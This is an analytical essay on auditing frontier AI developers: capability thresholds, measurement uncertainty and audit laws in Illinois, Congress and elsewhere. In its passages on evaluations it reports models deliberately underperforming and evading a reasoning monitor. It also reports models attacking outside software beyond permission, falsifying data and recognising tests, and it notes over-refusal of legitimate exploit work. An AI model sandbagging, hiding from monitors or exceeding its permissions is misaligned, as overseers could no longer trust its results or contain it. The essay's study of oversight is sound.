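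Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Even a level 3 audit would cost little next to the $1 billion or more that Anthropic expects to invest in AI safety alongside Accenture. The estimates for the top two levels may well be too low, since much of the technology does not exist yet. Smaller developers would find the cost harder to afford. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, co-wrote a September paper warning of "regulatory moats", or rules that protect established companies from competitors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

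### Too few auditors

Even with enough money, it would take time to find or train people who understand both frontier AI and auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining large professional firms with small specialist groups, training academics to do part of the work, and creating a tiered system of accreditation. Many of those who know the technology best own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but let others on the team keep theirs if they disclose them. Auditors might also refuse to audit the riskiest companies for fear of lawsuits, so Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for work done in good faith.

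Independence rules borrowed from accountancy could make the shortage worse. Other fields usually treat a client as too important to an auditor if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues name seven companies in their comparison of the industry's risk policies, so the firm would have to audit all of them, leaving no second auditor to check its judgement. They acknowledge the problem and suggest that the threshold for AI may have to be higher. A firm with plenty of other business could stay below the limit more easily, but it would probably know less about frontier AI.

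*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, rejects the shortage as an argument against the Illinois law, because the required audits do not begin until 2028 and the law itself should encourage people to enter the field. It adds that these audits are relatively modest, since they check only whether a developer follows its own published framework. This reply is fair for that kind of audit but less convincing for level 3, where each company would need several teams for years.

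### False reassurance

A company could advertise a level 1 result as proof of safety, and few customers would look up what level 1 means. Brundage and colleagues point out the same problem in financial auditing, where after more than a century the public still tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. They also warn that companies may learn to satisfy the audit criteria without becoming safer.

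The AI Assurance Levels proposal's main remedy is an independent body to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect completed audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation. One proposed test is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like the two-team comparison for the emergency stop. The body could make the levels mean the same thing from one report to the next, but it would need new laws to have real power.

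A body that disciplines auditors would not fully answer Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta. She argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up. Such a body would have no power over a developer that receives an accurate, damning report and releases its model anyway. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could refuse to buy AI systems without an audit, and that insurers could charge unaudited companies more. Both measures would put pressure on developers that want government contracts or insurance, but they might matter little to a company that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use.

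The proposal by Brundage and colleagues does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. They say that extending audits to countries such as China raises cultural and political problems they did not address. They also assume that other protections will exist, including for whistleblowers. That assumption matters most at the upper levels, where an employee's tip may be the only sign of a hidden training run.

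### AVERI since its launch

The levels are still sketches, and auditors would need much more detail to apply them consistently. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described plans to help provide that detail. AVERI helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. AEF-1 mainly covers the terms of an evaluation, such as disclosing the evaluator's access, conflicts of interest and any limits on publication. Brundage called it an early "bronze standard" and wanted a more detailed "gold standard" for full audits. The gold standard might specify, for example, when auditors should see information about training and whether they should use company laptops.

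AVERI planned pilot projects with companies, though it does not intend to become a regular auditor. It has developed BenchRisk, a method for rating the quality of the tests that companies run on their models. An auditor could use it on a company's private tests and publish the rating without revealing the questions.

As of early December 2026, AVERI does not appear to have published a gold standard or the results of a pilot audit. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, which also supports the Annex, and the AI Underwriting Company. The latter has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, so it has a commercial interest in audits becoming more common. Brundage says no donor provides most of the money. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have also offered AVERI free use of their models, and AVERI's standards would govern audits of these companies.

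## Auditing when the capability threshold is unknown: GPT-6 Astra and other cases

An auditor of frontier AI may not know at what level of capability danger begins, how capable a given model is, or how soon a more capable one will arrive. More access helps the auditor find out what the model can do, but it doesn't answer the other two questions.

Developers often have little evidence for where to set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether Astra could help an expert create a new biological threat. In one of them, the model predicts how easily newly discovered bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors. OpenAI set the threshold at a score of 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting it was difficult. Astra scored no more than 0.45. But nobody has shown that a model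 scoring 0.7 is harmless or that one scoring 0.8 is dangerous, and OpenAI notes that the task is less threatening than the real-world problem it represents.

### OpenAI's two judgements about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working code to exploit them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

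On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It had come to this view the night before, after several days of internal tests. It tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted network access and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

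By 18 August, OpenAI was describing "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the release to further safeguards: training that makes the model refuse more harmful requests, closer monitoring of high-risk users, and a monitor that can stop a task when the model seems to exceed its instructions. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

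OpenAI therefore introduced most of the internal controls when it made the weaker judgement, more than three weeks before it made the stronger one. If it had waited for proof, its staff could have spent those weeks running a Critical model under the old rules.

### What would confirm them

The August statement is easy to support, because a few strong test results are enough to make "cannot rule out" true. An auditor would learn more from the dates, and the records should show when the first worrying result came in, who saw it, and which Astra workloads kept running before OpenAI paused them. The dates matter because a company that takes a month to notice that it cannot rule out a capability goes without the controls for that month.

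To confirm the September judgement, the auditor needs evidence of what Astra did. Its perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, is weak evidence because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently, and during this test Astra discovered and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

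The best evidence comes from Astra's attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to give Astra ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. An auditor could rerun the finished exploit on a clean copy of that release and check the logs for hints from the supervisors. Without the second attempt, the auditor would have had to treat the browser result as incomplete.

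Even if both attacks hold up, the auditor has to decide whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. Outside evidence makes this harder. Irregular, the company whose test environment had let Claude onto the internet, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a popular database and a modern phone, but it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Irregular's browser tests was run with the sandbox switched off.

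The two sets of results may differ because the targets did, or because OpenAI let Astra make more effort, with up to 64 copies working together. An auditor could reasonably agree that OpenAI was right to apply its Critical safeguards, but qualify the claim that Astra meets the first condition as written. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to reach this conclusion, since it delayed the release, which makes the conclusion more believable. (A company might also enjoy telling customers how powerful its model is.)

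A third claim, that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, also needs evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs. But the system card also includes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when it hadn't been told whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when it had been told that it was. An auditor who saw only OpenAI's test would have had a much more favourable impression.

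### Anthropic's "not CB-2"

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had passed its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next one, CB-2. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, a model reaches CB-2 when it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new weapon.

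Anthropic had made the same distinction for Claude Opus 5 in July, saying it would "treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". It used almost the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5. To confirm that Anthropic is doing this, an auditor mainly has to check that the CB-1 protections are in place. Whether the model actually has the capabilities matters less, because Anthropic has already accepted the consequences of assuming that it does.

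"Not CB-2" is much harder to confirm, because no number of failures shows that Claude cannot help design a weapon, whereas one verified exploit is enough to show that Astra can break into a browser. MCNAIR, which examined the same finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, concluded that it rested mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. People are probably the best judges of such qualities, but few are qualified, and those who are have little time. If 20 expert teams tried and all failed, the success rate could still be almost 14%, according to the zero-failure formula used for the emergency stop.

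The auditor would therefore want to know how many experts took part, how long they had, whether they used a version of the model without refusals, and whether Anthropic had decided beforehand what counted as success. If the experts' notes show that they often came close to succeeding, "not CB-2" may be true for only a few more months.

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has also put less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. This is sensible because nobody can place the thresholds exactly, but auditors can check a score more easily than a broad judgement.

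### A 40-hour threshold and a model somewhere between 8.5 and 55

METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview show how uncertain a model's position can be even when the measure is a number. METR tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, so it measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works.

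METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose a catalogue required stronger containment for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, a normal working week. Because 40 hours falls inside the interval, the auditor could not tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

If this is a 95% interval and the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 40 hours is about 10%. That probability accounts only for chance variation in the results METR has. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so an auditor could not safely place the model below even a 60-hour threshold, which is outside the interval.

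In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, however, a forecaster estimates the horizon at 87 hours and thinks it probably exceeds 40, partly because Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks is a very small sample, though. A model that succeeded on only 30% of such tasks would still complete at least two of three about 22% of the time.

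The threshold would also have to specify a success rate. A hacker who can keep trying needs much less than 50%, because 22 independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 90% chance of at least one success. An agent that must stay hidden from its developer would need a much higher rate, because a single failure could end the attempt. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% reliability because measuring it would require many more tasks.

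### When a test understates the model

The interval also holds only if the model performed as well as it could. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, and the Astra tests include an example. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct.

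These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so the adjustment added 16. If the original score counted every refusal as wrong, Astra answered 86% of the other 44 questions correctly. It might have done worse on the questions it refused, so 90% is a cautious upper limit. An auditor should ask for both scores, and preferably for results from a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology anyway, so the adjustment did not change its overall decision.

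Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without being told how many did. Some interim versions worked out that only one did because the name of a setting contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test.

Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct for. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own. These results don't show that Astra does try, but they weaken any finding that a model is below a threshold. They don't weaken the evidence from a demonstrated exploit.

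Evaluation awareness mainly affects tests of how a model behaves. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and found that its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7%. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

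This caution is reasonable because models may not write down every suspicion that they are being tested, so the share of affected runs could be much higher than 41.1%, and an auditor has no reliable way to measure it. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The caution would look excessive if awareness affected only 41.1% of those 10,000 runs, since the rate would then rise only from 0.17% to 0.29%, assuming all the falsifying happened in the other runs.

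### How fast a conclusion ages

If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, it grows about 2.8-fold during a six-month audit. An auditor who measured a 16-hour horizon at the start would sign the report when the newest models were at about 45 hours, past the hypothetical threshold. An unchanged model doesn't follow this trend, though better tools and prompts can lengthen its time horizon. The trend matters most when the conclusion covers a company rather than a single model, because developers often replace their best model.

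By the same arithmetic, an auditor can conclude that a company's models will stay below 40 hours for the next six months only if the upper end of today's interval is below 40 / 2.8, or about 14 hours. For Mythos Preview, the upper end was about 3.4 times METR's reported figure. With an interval that wide, the measured horizon would have to be below about four hours, a level leading models passed some time ago. A longer set of tasks would narrow the interval and help more than a faster audit.

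The interval for Mythos Preview also makes the timing very uncertain. If the true figure was 8.5 hours, the best models would reach 40 hours in about nine months. If it was 16 hours, they would get there in just over five months, and if it was 55 hours, they had already passed 40.

### Five responses and what they cost

A company or auditor can respond to this uncertainty in at least five ways. The table applies each to Mythos Preview and the hypothetical 40-hour threshold.

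| Response | What would happen to the model | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls whenever the company cannot rule out the threshold | Full controls at once | When doubt first arose and when controls began |
| An earlier warning level, such as 14 hours | Preparations begin at once | Whether the warning led to action |
| Controls that depend on access and autonomy | Controls depend on its tools and permissions | Permissions and logs |
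| An expiry date and retest triggers | Any conclusion lapses within months | Dates, model versions and retests |
| No conclusion on capability | The auditor reports the interval only | Whether better evidence was obtainable |

OpenAI used the first response for Astra. Anthropic did the same in 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a biological-weapons threshold. This approach makes sense when wrongly omitting the controls would be much worse than applying them unnecessarily. If the harm the controls would prevent is 100 times as great as the burden they impose, they are worth applying even at a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold.

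These controls still hinder legitimate work. By default, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% for defenders whom OpenAI has approved. Defenders use such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, so security staff without approval lose that help. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If Astra had turned out to be well below Critical, much of this restriction would have been unnecessary. Because better tests rarely prove that a model is incapable, controls adopted because a company "cannot rule out" a capability may never end unless the company states what evidence would justify lifting them.

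An earlier warning level gives a company time to prepare. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias findings towards "not crossed", and that intermediate levels would push them back towards caution. But at the assumed rate of growth, a warning at 14 hours comes about six months before the 40-hour threshold, and a company whose models stopped improving at 30 hours would have prepared unnecessarily. Somebody also has to choose the warning level without knowing where danger begins, and staff may start to ignore the warning if every new model triggers it.

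Controls based on access avoid much of the measurement problem. A catalogue could require monitoring for any agent that can reach the internet or change a company's code, however capable it is. An auditor can verify those permissions much more easily than a time horizon, and the summer's breaches depended heavily on what the agents could reach. OpenAI already monitors all uses of Astra in which the model has tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A general rule would require spending compute on monitoring weak agents too. It would also miss a chatbot that has no tools but gives someone good advice on making a weapon, so it would work better against loss of control than against misuse.

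Expiry dates limit how long anyone can rely on an old result. In 2025, Anthropic's triggers for a full retest were a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Six months would be too long if the horizon grew 2.8-fold in that period. At that rate, a company would have to retest about every 2.3 months, or five times a year, to keep growth between tests to 50%. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, so testing one model line would take at least five to ten weeks a year from evaluators who are already scarce. Retesting after material changes, as the AI Assurance Levels proposal suggests, would use their time better, with a fixed date as a backstop.

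The auditor can also issue a disclaimer, declining to conclude. This is the most honest answer to "is this model below 40 hours?" when the interval includes 40, but it gives readers little to act on. Auditors might also come to prefer disclaimers because nobody can later prove them wrong. Readers lose less if the auditor issues a disclaimer only on capability and still concludes on the controls. For Astra, an auditor might be unable to confirm that the model could attack "many" hardened systems, yet find clear evidence that OpenAI paused the right workloads in August.

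A combination of approaches is probably best. Controls based on access could apply to every agent, stricter controls could apply when a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a severe threshold, and every conclusion could have an expiry date. The auditor would then seldom need to know exactly how capable a model is.

### Who should set the threshold

At present, developers mostly set their own capability thresholds. They know their models best. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the Critical level, so it could not have chosen the threshold to suit Astra's results. But a developer can change the wording later. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy redefined CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. CB-2 previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model must be able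 to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

Anthropic calls the new wording of the threshold a clarification, and it may be one. But the new wording sounds harder to meet, so a model could meet the old version and not the new one even if its capabilities hadn't changed. An auditor should test the model against both versions and report any difference in the results.

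Although the auditor is independent of the company, letting the auditor set the threshold instead would leave nobody independent to question it, because the auditor would be judging their own criteria. Suppose an auditor chooses 40 hours, measures a model at 38, and issues a clean report. If new evidence suggests that danger begins at 20 hours, the auditor has to admit that the threshold was wrong and the report was misleading. The auditor therefore has a stake in defending the 40-hour threshold, much as the company would.

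The public should decide how much risk to accept, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. A public body would be better placed than a company to make that decision, with technical advice from developers and evaluators. It should choose the threshold before the test results are in, publish its reasons, and revise the threshold on a fixed schedule. It could still be wrong about what level of capability is dangerous, and would probably respond to new evidence more slowly than a company.

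Auditors can contribute without choosing the threshold. They can report that a threshold is too vague to test, as "many hardened systems" arguably is, and they can show how the audit's result depends on the threshold chosen. For Mythos Preview, the auditor could report that the interval lies entirely above a threshold of 8 hours, includes thresholds of 20 and 40 hours, and lies below one of 60 hours, where METR warns that the measurement is unreliable. A regulator who later settles on 20 hours could use that report without paying for another audit.

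## Laws and agreements that call for audits

Legislators could settle some questions that auditors cannot, such as how much risk a developer may take. So far they have mostly left this to the developers. In Illinois, an auditor will decide whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, a licensed verifier would also decide whether the largest companies' safeguards are good enough, but nobody yet knows how to apply the bill's standard.

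### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. Its definitions and structure closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The main addition is an annual independent audit, which has no equivalent in either state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

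The details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, before final passage, so the enacted wording may differ slightly. The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The developer must also avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the company's reasons for them, and assesses its internal controls in detail. That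 assessment includes whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power to do the job.

The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections of the law, so the auditor does not have to check them. The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to serious incidents, but a company could follow its framework and still fail to report an incident to the state. Illinois counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not have qualified as loss of control, though it might have qualified as a model deceiving its developer.

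### Following a framework and having a good one

If a company promises to pause a suspicious training run within 30 minutes of an alert and takes 45, the auditor would report a deviation. The auditor might find nothing wrong at a company that promises to act "promptly" and takes a day. The Illinois attorney general can also seek fines when a company breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

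A company can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor should therefore judge each decision against the version in force when it was made, and list whatever the company loosened during the year.

The auditor may still have to consider whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a company publicly claims that its safeguards keep catastrophic risk very low, the auditor can hardly decide whether the claim is misleading without assessing the safeguards. But the company has a defence if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor can also criticise a badly designed control when assessing internal controls, though the act does not list the controls a company should have.

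Illinois requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has established any for frontier AI safety. An auditor could borrow procedures from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), but a term like "promptly" would probably fail the board's requirement that audit criteria be reliable. The act has no rule for an auditor who finds a framework too vague to audit. Such an auditor would do best to identify the vague passages and decline to give a conclusion on them.

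### Independence, access and penalties

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. It is unclear whether "financial interest" includes a large consulting business. If the term covers only holdings such as shares, a firm in Accenture's position at Anthropic might qualify. The auditor also needs experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, so an accountancy firm could qualify by hiring specialists. No public body licenses the auditors or inspects their work.

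The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor has no express right to interview staff or run live tests, so testing an emergency stop, for example, would depend on the developer's cooperation. This is a serious gap, because a document review would probably have missed several of the failures behind the 2026 breaches.

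The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state has a right to see the report, but the company can make the same redactions, so officials may learn little more than the public does.

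Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost, so a company that skipped its first audit might save money. The damage to its reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

### A federal test of sufficiency

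Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill would require "large" developers to have an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks, in nearly the same words as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

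The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2.5%. One verifier might estimate the chance at 0.1% and find the safeguards adequate, while another might estimate it at 5% and find them inadequate, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

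This standard also permits more risk as a model becomes more useful. If the benefits doubled to $100 billion, a 5% yearly chance of the same catastrophe would be just about acceptable. Many people would reject that trade, especially if they bore the risk and others got most of the benefits. A fixed upper limit on the risk, whatever the benefits, would be easier to defend, although counting benefits makes some sense because a model that helps protect hospitals against cyberattacks may reduce other risks.

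The bill leaves the methods to the verifiers. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan with its tests and measures, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would approve the plan only if every part was adequate. This resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that such a market would attract talented people and let each verifier build a track record.

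Track records work well when failures are common enough to count, but ten years without a catastrophe would reveal little about which of two verifiers was stricter. A developer choosing between them might prefer the more lenient one. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards, but would first have to show that they were inadequate. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. That could persuade more firms to enter the field, but it would give verifiers one less reason to be careful.

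Other parts of the bill would improve on Illinois. Verifiers would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. They would report at least every six months, describe any material limits on their access, and correct an earlier conclusion within seven days of deciding it no longer held. The government could see the unredacted report. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, such as shutting out a verifier.

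A company would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier's findings, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response was enough. The company would not necessarily have to fix what the verifier found, though the Under Secretary could make some corrections compulsory by regulation. The fines in this part of the bill cover matters such as refusing access or making false statements, and an adverse opinion alone does not trigger one. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

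The bill also defines serious incidents more broadly than Illinois does. Loss of control of a model would be reportable even if it harmed nobody. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test sandbox.

### Where the federal bill stands

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, OpenAI backed the independent audits but not the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

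Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bill's prospects. Trahan is reworking it and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

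The rewrite matters a great deal for Illinois because the July bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unreleased ten days later.

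It may be hard to decide which law is stronger, because each covers some companies that the other doesn't. The July federal bill would require compliance audits of developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit only in Illinois. One with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need an audit only under the federal bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are more protective.

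### California, the EU and the White House

California has also considered using private bodies to judge safety. SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers and models, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. A registry makes auditors easier to find and discipline, but it does not specify what they should check. Legislators amended both bills repeatedly, so these details apply only to the 2025 versions.

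The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators supply evidence about a model, while the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so this is not an audit of the company.

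President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to press reports at the time, the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It could still lead to audits of all six companies well before 2028, but an external auditor needs criteria to audit against, and the reports describe none.

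In the table, "unclear" marks points that the press reports on the accord leave open.

| Law or agreement | Status | Object of the audit | Criteria | Who may audit | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 2028 | Compliance with the act's framework section | The act and the company's own framework | Competent third party with no financial interest | Summary and redacted report |
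| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Compliance with the framework | The company's own framework | Much as in Illinois | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill | Adequacy of safeguards | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed verifier | Summary and redacted report; government can see everything |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills, 2025 versions; certification optional | Developers and models | Certifier's plan | Designated certifiers (SB 813); registered auditors (AB 1405) | Varies by bill |
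| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to binding duties | The model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies | The company's own risk criteria | Qualified independent evaluators | Summaries where needed |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Unclear; includes internal controls | Unclear | External auditor | Unclear |

### What pilots could settle before 2028

The Cloud Security Alliance plans its pilots for 2027, just before the Illinois duty begins. The pilots could help most with the assessment of internal controls. Illinois requires a detailed assessment but does not list the controls it should cover. An auditor could compare a developer's controls with the Annex and explain each difference, without treating every missing control as a violation.

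The Annex could also gain legal force indirectly. Illinois requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a developer wrote in its framework that it follows the Annex, the auditor would have to check the Annex controls, and the attorney general could seek a fine if the developer broke them. This would make strict controls riskier to adopt, so developers might endorse the Annex in general terms without promising to follow it.

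Pilots could also clarify what "substantially complied" means. Suppose a developer followed its release procedure for 19 of 20 models and skipped it for the most capable one. It complied in 95% of cases, but most people would call the exception serious. Several audit teams could judge a set of cases like this, and the organisers could publish the results as guidance.

The pilots could show which controls an auditor cannot test from documents alone. If two audit teams approved an emergency stop after reviewing its documents, and a drill then showed that it did not work, Illinois legislators would have a good reason to give auditors a right to run live tests. Companies and auditors could also agree to such tests by contract without waiting for the law to change.

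If the Alliance doesn't publish its tested Annex until December 2027, developers will have only a few weeks to use it before the audit duty starts. Early results in the summer would be more useful, even if the catalogue was still incomplete. The first audits will probably take much of 2028 anyway, because an auditor needs a period of operation to examine and the act sets no date for the first report.

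### Should the law fix the criteria now?

Without common criteria, the 2028 reports will be hard to compare. A company with a demanding framework could look worse than one that promised little, and the first auditors' habits could become the accepted standard before anyone has checked whether they are good. Developers would strongly influence those habits because they choose the auditors and write the frameworks. If legislators wait for a mature science of AI safety, the systems they are worried about may be built before they act.

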